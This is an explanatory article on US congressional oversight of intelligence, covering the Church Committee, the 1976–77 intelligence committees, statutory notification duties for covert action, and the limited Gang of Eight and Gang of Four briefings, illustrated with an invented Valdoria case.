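# Gang of Eight notifications and the limits of congressional intelligence oversight

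## Why did Congress create intelligence committees?

A Gang of Eight notification is a briefing in which the executive branch tells only eight members of Congress about a covert action. The eight are the party leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, plus the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. US law ordinarily requires the executive branch to inform all members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Presidents use the narrower notice for operations they consider too sensitive to share with both full committees. The question of who in Congress should hear about secret programs has recently come up about the government's classified work with companies building the most capable AI models. Congress created the committees about fifty years ago, and the dispute over restricted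 notice goes back to its reasons for doing so.

Executive branch officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and they mark it confidential, secret or top secret according to how bad the damage would be. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see material up to a given level. Members of Congress have access because of the office they hold and do not go through this check, but their staff do. The intelligence community is the group of agencies that gather and analyze intelligence. It includes the CIA; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; other Defense Department agencies; and offices inside the FBI and the State, Treasury and Energy Departments.

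A covert action is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the US role, for instance by secretly paying for a propaganda campaign or arming rebels. The results may be visible, but the government hides its part in them, whereas in a clandestine activity, such as running a spy inside a foreign ministry, it hides the operation itself. A covert action requires the president to determine, normally in writing, that the operation is necessary and important to national security. This determination is called a finding.

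### Oversight by a few chairmen

When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it made no special arrangement for overseeing it. The job fell almost by default to the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, whose chairmen set up small informal subcommittees of members they trusted. L. Britt Snider, who wrote the CIA's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008) with access to the agency's files, found that these subcommittees seldom met. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951, and the Senate Appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. Usually nobody made a transcript, and often the only record was a memo by someone from the CIA who attended. Directors kept the most sensitive subjects for private talks with a chairman, sometimes over breakfast or at the chairman's home. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence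 Notifications* (2013) cites observers who described the notifications of those years as oral and often cursory.

According to a history published by the CIA, members of Congress were reluctant to hear about the agency's work. Walter Pforzheimer, the CIA's legislative counsel at the time, recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen." The CIA has an obvious interest in this account, but there is good evidence for it from Congress. In a 1956 Senate debate, Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, explained that asking questions might bring him information he "would rather not have."

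That debate concerned a proposal by Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, for a joint congressional committee to oversee the CIA. He first proposed it in 1953, six months into his first Senate term, and had 35 cosponsors by 1955. President Eisenhower and the committee chairmen opposed it. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), ten of the cosponsors voted against the bill, which lost 59 to 27.

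The old arrangement had its merits. Snider found almost no trace of leaks from the subcommittees, and the CIA sometimes kept their members informed. In early 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told two House subcommittees about the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed that April. But the subcommittees had very few staff, who listened to briefings and did not investigate.

Under this system, congressional overseers did little when they learned of serious CIA abuses in 1973. That year James Schlesinger, the new CIA director, discovered that the agency had unwittingly helped a White House team that burgled a psychiatrist's office, and he demanded to know what else he had not heard about. The inspector general assembled 693 pages, which became known as the "family jewels." They described mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people, and dealings with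 organized crime in connection with plans to assassinate Fidel Castro. William Colby, who was about to succeed Schlesinger, briefed four senior members of the armed services committees. Three of them took his word that the activities had ended. The fourth, Lucien Nedzi of Michigan, who chaired the House subcommittee and was by most accounts a diligent overseer, asked for the compilation and read it but took no further action.

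### What came out in 1974 and after

Congress began by requiring reports on covert action. In April 1974 Colby told Nedzi's subcommittee, in closed session, about CIA propaganda aimed at keeping Salvador Allende from winning Chile's 1970 presidential election. He told only Nedzi that the agency had also explored a military coup at President Nixon's direction. Another congressman, Michael Harrington, used a House rule to read the transcript and leaked its substance. In the uproar that followed, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed on December 30, 1974. The CIA could now carry out a covert action only after the president had made a finding and had it reported to six committees: armed services, foreign affairs and appropriations in each chamber. The number rose to eight when Congress created the two intelligence committees.

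Eight days before Ford signed, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA was running a large domestic operation against the antiwar movement. Much of the story came from the family jewels. Snider writes that the oversight subcommittees "had known nothing of these activities." That was true of most of their members, but Colby had told four of them. Neither chamber now trusted its existing overseers to investigate. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 for a select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and put none of the CIA subcommittees' leaders on it.

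The Church Committee worked for fifteen months and conducted more than 800 interviews. Some of it was theater. At the first televised hearing Church held up a CIA poison dart gun, and critics, as the Senate's page *Church Committee Created* recounts, took the whole exercise for a vehicle for his presidential ambitions. The numbers in the committee's final report are harder to dismiss. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gives the scale of several programs:

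- The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters inside the United States between 1953 and 1973, and built from them a computer index of almost 1.5 million names. The program, code-named HTLINGUAL, covered mail to the Soviet Union and China, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). One intercepted letter was addressed to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president.
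- Three telegraph companies secretly supplied the NSA with millions of private telegrams from 1947 to 1975, under an arrangement known as Project SHAMROCK.
- In Operation CHAOS, which ran from 1967 to 1973, the CIA indexed some 300,000 people and kept separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

The FBI's headquarters alone held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The Bureau investigated the NAACP for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections, although a report from the first year had found that the group strongly tended to avoid them. The committee saw a pattern in which officials began programs with limited aims, such as catching foreign spies, and then expanded them to cover lawful political activity.

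The Church Committee blamed every branch for these abuses. It said Congress had "failed to exercise sufficient oversight" and had seldom questioned what its appropriations were paying for. Mansfield, by then the Senate's majority leader, went further and told a Senate hearing that the abuses were the direct result of congressional neglect. That explanation seems too simple, because the committee also found that agencies had sometimes started improper programs on their own and concealed them from officials they had a duty to inform. Members who asked more questions might still have received incomplete answers. Nedzi did ask, and he got the compilation and read it, but he had no precedent for what a member of Congress should do next.

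The Church Committee recommended a permanent Senate committee devoted to intelligence, which Church, its chairman, called the most important of its recommendations. It did not conclude that the country should give up secret intelligence. It considered a total ban on covert action but decided against one, according to the CIA's *The Church Committee Meets*, and it rejected Church's description of the CIA as a "rogue elephant."

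The House inquiry went badly. Its first chairman, Nedzi, lost the confidence of his fellow Democrats in June 1975, when the *New York Times* revealed that he had known about the family jewels. Otis Pike of New York took over and turned the inquiry to what intelligence cost and whether the agencies had predicted the major events of the previous ten years. Pike's committee then approved its report for release without the security review it had promised the executive branch. The full House voted 246 to 124 to suppress the report, but within three weeks the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, had printed a leaked version. The House never identified the leaker. The leak gave an example to people who doubted that Congress could keep a secret, and the House put off creating its own permanent committee until 1977.

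### The two committees

In the Senate, the senior chairmen fought to keep their jurisdiction. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican who had sat on the Church Committee, wrote privately that the less Congress knew about the CIA, the better off the country was. The Rules Committee tried to replace the proposal with another temporary study group. Mansfield had a small group of senators write a compromise instead, and on May 19, 1976, the Senate adopted it as Senate Resolution 400. The House followed with House Resolution 658 in July 1977. Snider describes how the two bodies differed at the start:

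| | Senate committee (1976) | House committee (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 72–22 | 227–171 |
| Members | 15 | 13 |
| Party balance | Majority leads by one seat | In proportion to the House; nine Democrats and four Republicans at first |
| Longest service | Eight years | Six years |
| Senior minority member | Vice chairman, who presides when the chairman is away | Ranking member, who does not |
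| Staff | One staff for both parties | Separate majority and minority staffs |
| Tactical military intelligence | Armed Services kept control of the funds | Within the committee's jurisdiction |

The Senate committee's rules gave minority members the same access to its information as the majority had. The House committee had a more partisan design, so its rules did not give minority members equal access.

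Senate Resolution 400 is still in force in amended form, and its text appears in the U.S. Senate's *Standing Orders of the Senate* (2020). Eight seats on the intelligence committee go to members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary Committees, two from each, split evenly between the parties. The party leaders fill the remaining seats so that the majority has a one-vote margin, however large its lead in the Senate. The resolution allows fifteen members at most, but in 2026 the committee had seventeen, nine Republicans and eight from the Democratic side. The Senate majority and minority leaders are nonvoting members. The resolution no longer limits members to eight years, a rule the committee's founders meant to keep them from growing too close to the agencies.

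The Senate intelligence committee has jurisdiction over the CIA, the intelligence activities of every other department, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence community. It prepares the Senate's version of the intelligence authorization act, the annual law that sets intelligence spending limits and reporting duties. It has exclusive jurisdiction over legislation only for the CIA and the director's office. If a bill concerns another agency, such as the NSA, a committee that also has jurisdiction over the subject can ask to consider it for ten days. Other committees may also study any intelligence activity that directly affects matters in their own jurisdiction.

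The Senate intelligence committee has considerable powers on paper. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, take sworn testimony, and hire its own staff, whose clearances it determines in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. It must report to the Senate at least every quarter, and it can vote to make classified information public, subject to a procedure that lets the president object. However, it cannot veto intelligence activities. The resolution that created it calls on agencies to inform the committee of significant activities they anticipate, but allows them to proceed without doing so.

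Before 1975, ten or twelve members of Congress had access to CIA information at any one time. The two new committees raised that to 28, and within two years they had a combined staff of about 70. The other 500 or so members would still vote on secret budgets and programs on the word of a few colleagues. Some liberal Democrats opposed the House resolution for that reason, seeing it as a return to secret oversight by an elite few. The committees' supporters in effect offered a bargain. The agencies would open their secrets to a small group with the time and staff to examine them, the group would guard those secrets, and the rest of Congress would give up examining them.

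The committees took secrecy seriously. They built secure rooms and hired senior staff from the intelligence agencies. When the CIA was nervous about a document, they were ordinarily willing to limit who saw it or leave it with the agency. In return, the Senate's resolution asked the agencies to keep its committee "fully and currently informed," but as the Congressional Research Service notes, that language had no legal force, and the House resolution did not include it. In 1978, President Carter issued an executive order requiring the agencies to keep the committees informed, and Congress put the requirement into law in 1980.

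## What must the executive branch tell them?

The 1980 law gave the committees a right to information, and a later president could not withdraw that right by executive order. Its central phrase, "fully and currently informed," came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Alfred Cumming's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* (2006), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, the Senate committee chose the phrase because it had served Congress's atomic energy committee well for over thirty years. The senators expected agencies to volunteer information as well as answer questions, and to give as much detail as the committees required.

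Congress rewrote the law in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly supplied arms to Iran and did not tell Congress for months. The new law repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, as Conner notes in *Intelligence Oversight*. The rules are now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Section 3091 sets out a general duty to inform Congress, section 3092 deals with ordinary intelligence work, and section 3093 with covert action.

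### The general duty

Section 3091 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the president to ensure that the two committees are fully and currently informed of US intelligence activities. The 1980 law had placed this duty on the Director of Central Intelligence and the heads of agencies. Congress moved it to the president in 1991 because, the Senate committee reasoned, the president has authority over every department and may know of activities that others do not.

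The duty covers significant activities that an agency is still planning. The Senate committee took these to be important new programs and specific activities with major consequences for foreign policy. An agency can go ahead without the committees' approval, as it could under the Senate's 1976 resolution.

The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity to the committees, along with anything the government has done or plans to do to correct it. Under Section 3091, officials may not use the law on protecting secrets to withhold information from the committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure.

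The statute barely defines "intelligence activities." It specifies only that the term includes covert action and financial intelligence.

### Intelligence work other than covert action

Agencies spend most of their effort gathering and analyzing information. For this and other intelligence activities besides covert action, Section 3092 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved to keep the committees fully and currently informed, including about significant failures. They must also provide material that either committee requests for its work, which since 2010 has expressly included the legal basis for an activity. Reports on significant plans and failures must be in writing, give the relevant facts, and explain why the plan or failure matters.

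These duties apply only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters." A source might be a foreign official who passes documents to the CIA, and a method might be a way of tapping a cable.

Congress meant the exception to be narrow. In 1991 the Senate committee adopted its 1980 explanation, quoted by Cumming, that in "extremely rare circumstances" an agency might decide not to share "certain sensitive aspects" of an operation or collection program. That would cover leaving out an informant's name, but it is hard to read it as covering the concealment of an entire program. However, the explanation appears only in committee reports. The statute does not mention rarity or define "exceptionally sensitive," and it leaves the first judgment to the officials who hold the information.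 Cumming found nothing else in the law that would let them choose how many committee members hear about an activity that is not a covert action.

The statute also leaves open which plans and failures are "significant." The Director of National Intelligence gives guidance on this in Intelligence Community Directive 112. Under its 2017 revision, ODNI's *Congressional Notification* (ODNI is the director's office), the head of each agency decides whether something is reportable. Significant planned activities include:

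- activities with a foreseeable and significant risk of exposure, compromise and loss of life;
- activities that the agency expects to have a major impact on important foreign policy or national security interests;
- new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier operations;
- significant activities that the president or the National Security Council has specifically ordered;
- extensive reorganizations, and significant purchases or unusual budget changes that concern Congress;
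- transfers of defense articles, personnel services or controlled equipment worth more than $1 million to a recipient outside the agency.

Significant failures include large losses of classified information, a potentially widespread breakdown in a collection system, and major errors of analysis that significantly affected policy. As a matter of policy, agencies must also report a longer list of events, such as deaths during intelligence work, major cost overruns, the termination of a significant contract, and activities likely to significantly affect Americans' privacy or civil liberties. The directive's lists are not exhaustive, and an agency that is unsure whether to report something should report it.

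An agency has 14 days to send written notice, but the period starts only when its head, or someone the head designates, makes a final determination that a significant activity should be reported. If an agency takes three months to decide, it can send the notice three and a half months after the event and still meet the deadline. The directive requires agencies to have internal procedures for identifying such matters in time, but it sets no deadline for the decision.

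Two other deadlines are less flexible. An agency's general counsel must report a significant new legal interpretation within 30 days after the agency starts an activity that relies on it. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of policy directives and guidance* (2020) requires the Director of National Intelligence to notify the committees within 15 days after the president issues a policy directive that assigns tasks or responsibilities to the intelligence agencies.

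Agencies have applied the directive unevenly. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016) records the committee's frustration with the "varied scope, quality, and timeliness" of written notices from the Defense Department and the military services. The department had no comprehensive policy on when to notify Congress of intelligence activities. The committee directed that $20 million for intelligence management in the defense secretary's office not be spent until the department issued guidance and certified that it was complying with the law.

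### Covert action

The rules for covert action are stricter and apply to the president personally. They appear in section 3093, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The president must first make a finding, and under the next section of the code no agency may spend money on a covert action until that finding exists. A finding must:

- determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security;
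- be in writing, although in an emergency the president may decide first, provided that someone records the decision at the time and turns it into a written finding within 48 hours;
- name every US agency that may fund the action or take a significant part in it;
- disclose whether the president expects to use a third party outside the government's control, such as a foreign government, to fund the action or carry it out.

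A finding cannot authorize an action that has already happened, except within the 48 hours allowed in an emergency. It also cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute. Section 3093 does not mention international law.

The law also prohibits any covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." Because the prohibition depends on intent, the CIA would not necessarily break the law if it planted a false story in a foreign newspaper and American papers repeated it. The agency would break the law if it planted the story to reach American readers.

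Most of these conditions first became statute in 1991, according to the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), the report by the members of both chambers who settled the final text. An earlier version had failed over the role of third parties. It treated any US request that a foreign government or private citizen conduct a covert action as a covert action itself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) recounts that both chambers passed that bill by voice vote after the administration had advised that President George H. W. Bush would sign it. He refused, and in a White House memorandum of November 1990 he objected that the provision claimed to regulate the president's diplomacy. Congress removed the language about requests. A finding must still disclose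 that a third party will take part, but it need not name the third party.

The president must report a finding to the committees in writing as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins. The chair of each committee receives a signed copy. Two exceptions allow the president to limit the report to eight congressional leaders, or to give no advance notice and inform the committees afterwards.

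Once an operation is under way, the president must also give written notice of any significant change to it and of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. In judging what is significant, the president must consider factors including the risk to life, the cost, the danger of exposing sources, and the likely damage to diplomatic relations if the activity became public. Agencies must keep the committees informed of covert actions, including significant failures, although the "due regard" exception applies here too.

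### The military exemption

The definition of covert action excludes activities such as intelligence gathering, traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, as well as "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. The military exemption causes the most difficulty, because soldiers can do many of the same things as CIA officers and the statute does not define "traditional" military activities.

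The conferees explained in 1991 what they meant by "traditional military activities." Military personnel must act under the direction and control of a US military commander, and the activity must relate to hostilities involving US forces. If fighting has not started, the president or defense secretary must have approved both the activity and the planning for hostilities. The United States must also intend to acknowledge its role in the operation as a whole, though it can hide its part in the particular activity. Under this test, commandos could secretly disable a radar station the night before an announced air campaign without a presidential finding. If the CIA secretly helped them, its part might still be a covert action.

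Routine support includes logistics for an acknowledged operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) quotes examples that the Senate committee considered more than routine, including secretly recruiting or training foreigners to help with a possible US military operation and secretly trying to change public opinion in the target country. These activities require a finding even when the military carries them out.

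Officials often describe the choice as one between Title 50, which covers intelligence activities including covert action, and Title 10, which governs the armed forces. The choice determines which committees hear about an operation. The executive branch reports sensitive military activities under Title 10 to the four defense committees, the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each chamber. Only a few members sit on both a defense committee and an intelligence committee.

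The choice of title also affects timing. The intelligence committees should normally learn of a covert action before it starts, while the defense committees usually learn of military activities afterwards. The defense secretary must send the defense committees written notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber weapon or conducts an operation to kill or capture a particular person. These committees also get quarterly briefings on offensive cyber operations and monthly briefings on counterterrorism.

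This gives the Pentagon a reason to prefer the military label. A 2009 House report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, complained that the department described secret intelligence gathering as preparation for combat wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist." Activities with that label often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees, and the report expressed doubt that the defense committees would oversee work outside their jurisdiction.

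There is a case for the exemption, and Congress widened it in 2018. Commanders had struggled to get approval for secret cyber operations away from active battlefields because officials disagreed about whether these were covert actions, which require a finding. The conferees on that year's defense bill saw no reason to allow secret military activities on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in computer networks, and they accused the executive branch of having "squandered years" on the question. Secret military cyber operations now count as traditional military activities, even where there are no hostilities.

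President Bush wanted to keep the boundary flexible. In his signing statement (Bush, 1991), he called the new definition of covert action "unnecessary." He wrote that he would bear in mind the historic missions of the armed forces, one of which was to "influence foreign capabilities and intentions," a phrase that comes close to describing covert action.

### How late can "timely" notice be?

A president who gives no advance notice of a covert action must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress put that phrase in the 1980 law and has never specified a number of days. The 48-hour rule for findings sets a deadline only for putting an emergency decision in writing.

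The vagueness was partly deliberate. Senator Jacob Javits, who helped draft the 1980 law, told the Senate that Congress had never accepted presidents' claim to a constitutional right to withhold information, and that presidents had never given up that claim. He said the bill left "that dispute for another day."

It returned with Iran-Contra. On December 17, 1986, Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, defended the president's silence. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) gives his argument in several steps:

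1. The Constitution gives the president the conduct of foreign affairs, and secret negotiations and intelligence operations are at the heart of that power.
2. Lawyers should read an unclear statute in a way that avoids a conflict with the Constitution.
3. "Timely" is unclear. Where Congress wanted prompt reports it used the phrase "fully and currently informed," which the Senate committee had taken to require notice without delay.
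4. A fixed deadline would prevent the president from conducting secret operations that take longer than the deadline allows.
5. "Timely" therefore means as soon as the president judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success.

Cooper concluded that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. He acknowledged in a footnote that he had written under time pressure and had not tried to cover all the arguments on both sides.

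Cooper's fourth step is partly persuasive. President Carter had not planned to brief key lawmakers on the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until it was under way, and few people would have wanted him to risk a leak. But a rescue mission is over in days. Under Cooper's reading, an operation could run for years before the president had to notify the committees, and the president would decide when notice was due. Lloyd Cutler, who had been Carter's counsel, thought this went far beyond what Congress had agreed to. He said in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, a newspaper article from the time, that the wording gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months."

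Both intelligence committees rejected the opinion, and the Bush administration looked for a compromise. In May 1989 William Barr, Cooper's successor, drafted a letter interpreting the opinion more narrowly. According to Nicholas Rostow's White House memo *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (1989), Barr argued that a president could withhold notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, until those circumstances ended.

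Bush assured the committees in a letter of October 30, 1989, that he expected to give advance notice in almost all cases and otherwise to notify Congress "within a few days." If he withheld notice for longer, he wrote, he would be relying on his constitutional authority.

The conferees accepted part of this in 1991. They kept the words "in a timely fashion" but rejected Cooper's interpretation and wrote that they understood the phrase to mean within a few days. They also admitted that a statute could not take away a power that the Constitution gives the president. Neither intelligence committee believed the president had such a power, but the conferees thought only the courts could settle the question. The White House wrote to Senator Frank Murkowski, one of the conferees, that it was disappointed to have to address timely notice "yet another time."

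When Bush signed the law, he repeated his 1989 commitment and his claim that the Constitution allowed him to withhold some information. The commitment described only his own intentions. The conferees' interpretation is evidence of the statute's meaning but is not part of its text. A president who waited longer than a few days would contradict that interpretation, but could still claim a constitutional right to wait.

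### One operation under different rules

Suppose the United States wants to stop a shipment of missiles from passing through a port in Valdoria, an invented country. The CIA pays a customs clerk there for copies of shipping papers. This is intelligence gathering, so it does not require a finding. The head of the CIA decides whether it is significant enough for a written notice under Directive 112, and paying a single ordinary informant probably is not.

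Now suppose that the CIA pays the clerk to send the missiles to the wrong country, and the government intends to hide its role. This is a covert action. The president must sign a finding and report it in writing to both intelligence committees before the clerk acts. Other changes to the facts alter the duty again:

| Change to the covert action | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| The ship leaves in an hour and there is no time to write a finding | Someone records the president's decision at once, and a written finding follows within 48 hours. The president must still notify Congress before the action starts or explain afterwards why not. |
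| The president gives no advance notice, fearing that a leak would get the clerk killed | The president informs both committees "in a timely fashion," with reasons. The conferees took this to mean a few days. Under the 1986 opinion, it could mean after the operation ends. |
| An allied government pays the clerk on behalf of the United States | The finding discloses that a third party will take part. The committees receive notice at the usual time. |
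| The CIA later wants the clerk to sabotage the ship, which could kill its crew | The president sends the committees a new written notice, because the risk to life makes this a significant undertaking. |
| The clerk sends forged papers to American reporters to build support for sanctions | The law prohibits the operation, and a finding cannot authorize it. |
| Soldiers under a US commander pay the clerk, to prepare for an approved air strike that the United States will acknowledge | This is a traditional military activity. It does not require a finding, and the defense committees hear about it, usually afterwards. |
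| Soldiers pay the clerk, but nobody has approved planning for a strike | Recruiting a foreigner for a possible operation is more than routine support. The president must make a finding and notify the intelligence committees in advance. |
| Military hackers redirect the shipment on the defense secretary's orders, with no strike planned | Since 2018 this has counted as a traditional military activity. The defense committees receive written notice within 48 hours if the expected impact is great enough, and otherwise hear about it in a quarterly briefing. |

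## When may a president tell only eight members?

A president normally has to report a covert action to every member of both intelligence committees before it begins. Section 3093 allows one narrower form of advance notice, to the Gang of Eight only, when the president determines that extraordinary circumstances make the limit essential. Congress created this option in 1980, a few months after a failed hostage rescue in Iran that President Carter had not told it about in advance.

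### The hostage rescue and the 1980 law

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans hostage. Six other embassy employees escaped and hid with Canadian diplomats. *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider 2008) describes the CIA's part in both rescue operations. In January 1980 a CIA team posing as a Hollywood film crew brought the six disguises and passports, and they flew to Zurich. In April the military tried to rescue the hostages by helicopter. CIA operatives had scouted the embassy and bought trucks for the rescuers, and the agency had secretly landed a light plane in the desert to check that the ground would support refueling aircraft. The mission ended in the desert because three helicopters broke down. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a refueling plane and several Americans died.

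Both operations were covert actions, since neither was meant to gather intelligence. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment still required "timely" notice of covert actions to eight committees, but Carter told none of them until each operation was over. His CIA director, Stansfield Turner, then briefed the intelligence committees and later wrote that they "were not happy, but were understanding."

Most members sympathized with Carter. The Congressional Research Service quotes a senior Republican on the Senate committee who thought that telling more people put more lives in danger, and added, "To hell with the Congress." But Birch Bayh, the Indiana Democrat who chaired the committee, was furious. He thought Carter could easily have told the committee, and that anyone who leaked such a secret "would be hung up by his thumbs." He suggested that future presidents tell a special subcommittee of five or seven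 members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

Bayh's proposal to brief a few members was an improvement over briefing no one, which was the comparison he was making. Critics of the Gang of Eight usually compare it with briefing both full committees, and Congress loses a lot in that comparison. Which comparison is fairer depends on what a president would do without the option of briefing only eight members, which probably varies by president and operation.

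Congress adopted the idea in *Public Law 96-450* (1980), but chose eight leaders instead of a subcommittee. Four come from each party, regardless of which party controls either chamber. According to Erwin's Congressional Research Service report, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), the Senate committee expected these consultations to preserve secrecy and let congressional leaders "share the President's burden on difficult decisions." The law also cut the number of committees receiving covert action reports from eight to two, as the administration wanted. The sponsors could not publicly cite the CIA's role in the rescue missions as a reason for the new option because that role was still secret.

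The option to tell only eight members was originally broader. The text in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1980 report applied it to "any significant anticipated intelligence activity," which could include a sensitive new way of intercepting communications. Congress narrowed it to covert action in 1991.

By then the committees had reason to think that presidents would use it too freely. In November 1985 President Reagan signed a finding authorizing nonlethal aid to UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. The White House insisted on telling only the Gang of Eight. Four months later he approved weapons and other lethal aid, and this time the full committees received briefings. It seems strange that the milder program was kept more secret, but there may have been less to hide by the
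time of the second decision because UNITA's leader had since come to Washington to lobby Congress.

The committees complained in those years that the CIA was overusing the option. In 1985 William Casey, then the agency's director, proposed letting the president bypass the committees' leaders and tell only the four party leaders, or tell nobody until he chose to. Both committees refused. Snider records that Casey and the Senate committee reached a compromise in June 1986. The committee acknowledged the Gang of Eight option, and Casey promised to "make every reasonable effort" to inform the committee as soon as practicable. The House committee did not accept those terms, and the Iran-Contra scandal ended the negotiations that November.

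### What the law requires now

The U.S. Code sets out the current procedure in section 3093. A president who wants to restrict notice of a covert action must do the following:

1. Determine that limiting access to the finding is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States."
2. Report the finding to the Gang of Eight before the operation starts. The president may include other congressional leaders as well.
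3. Give the chair of each intelligence committee a signed copy of the finding.
4. Provide a written statement of the reasons for limiting access.
5. Notify all the other members of the two committees that only the leaders have received a finding, and give them a general description of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.
6. Notify the Gang of Eight in writing of any significant change to the operation or significant new undertaking, again with written reasons if access is limited.
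7. Within 180 days of a statement of reasons, either give all committee members access or send the Gang of Eight a new statement explaining why limited access is still essential.
8. Keep the written statements, and a record of which members received the finding or later notices and on what dates.

The president alone makes the determination in the first step, and the statute provides no way to contest it. The 180-day rule does not force disclosure either, because each new statement starts another 180 days and the law does not limit renewals. Eight renewals would keep an operation restricted for an entire four-year term. Erwin writes that the renewed statement goes to all committee members, but under the statute it goes only to the leaders who received the original notice.

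The fifth step matters because a member who does not know that a finding exists cannot ask about it. But the law sets no deadline for telling the other members, and the description can be very general. "A covert action in Africa" might be enough if the president had a reason to hide the country. The duty also covers only members of the two intelligence committees, so the president need not tell the rest of Congress that a restricted finding exists.

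In the Valdoria example, suppose the president signs the finding to bribe the customs clerk on March 1 and restricts notice to the eight leaders the same day. The leaders receive the finding and the reasons for the restriction before the clerk acts. The other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and perhaps that it concerns arms shipments. In May the CIA decides that the clerk should sabotage the ship, so the president sends the leaders a written notice with its own statement of reasons. By August 28 the president must open the original finding to both committees or renew the restriction. The May notice has a separate deadline in November.

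Paragraph (c)(3) requires the president to inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" when there was no advance notice. Two Congressional Research Service reports differ on when this paragraph applies. The 2023 report on covert action applies it to every Gang of Eight notice, which would mean that the full committees always get the details soon afterwards. Erwin's report applies it only when the president has told neither the committees nor the eight leaders beforehand.

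The statute supports Erwin's reading. The duty arises when a finding "is not reported pursuant to paragraph (1) or (2)," and paragraph (2) is the Gang of Eight option. The 180-day rule would also have little purpose if the president had to give both committees the details within days.

Erwin's reading has the odd result that a president who tells nobody in advance must soon inform both full committees, while one who tells eight leaders in advance can leave everyone else with a general description for years. Erwin infers that Congress had in mind operations that needed extra security for a short period at the start. The 1980 rescue attempt was such an operation, but a program to arm rebels can last a decade.

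### What Congress expected

The statute does not define "extraordinary circumstances" or "vital interests," and a president could plausibly apply those words to many covert actions. The conferees on the 1991 law described a narrower test, writing that the option was for a covert action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about it. They also expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of it just as tightly among its own officials.

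The second expectation is useful because someone with access to the facts could check it. It is hard to argue that telling a few dozen committee members would add much risk if several hundred officials and contractors already know about an operation, but much easier if only twenty people know. But the conferees put this standard in their explanatory statement and not in the law, so a president can meet the statutory test without meeting theirs.

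The sponsors of the 1980 law also expected the Gang of Eight to decide when to inform the other committee members. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said the full committees would be informed "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate." He expected the committees to write procedures for this, but Erwin found that their rules did not appear to include any. Members who took part in the notifications said the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures existed.

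Under Huddleston's plan, the president would have controlled the first briefing and Congress would have controlled what followed. The law never explicitly gave the eight leaders that control, but it did not forbid them to tell their colleagues. In practice, the leaders have accepted the executive branch's restrictions, including a ban on taking notes or consulting staff. The 180-day rule, which Congress added later, lets the president decide whether to open the finding to the committees.

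### The Gang of Four

Some restricted briefings go only to the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, leaving out the party leaders. The Congressional Research Service found no basis for these Gang of Four briefings in any statute or in either committee's rules. The custom is older than the committees and continued after Congress created them. Bayh recalled that Carter sometimes told him things without telling the full committee. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, kept a couple of these matters to themselves and shared a couple of others with the committee.

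Since 1980 the executive branch has generally used these briefings for sensitive intelligence gathering, but there have been exceptions. In March 1986 Reagan decided to send Stinger antiaircraft missiles to rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan, a major change to an existing covert action. Both committees had been considering the idea for a year, but Casey told only their leaders and staff directors about the decision, two days after Reagan made it.

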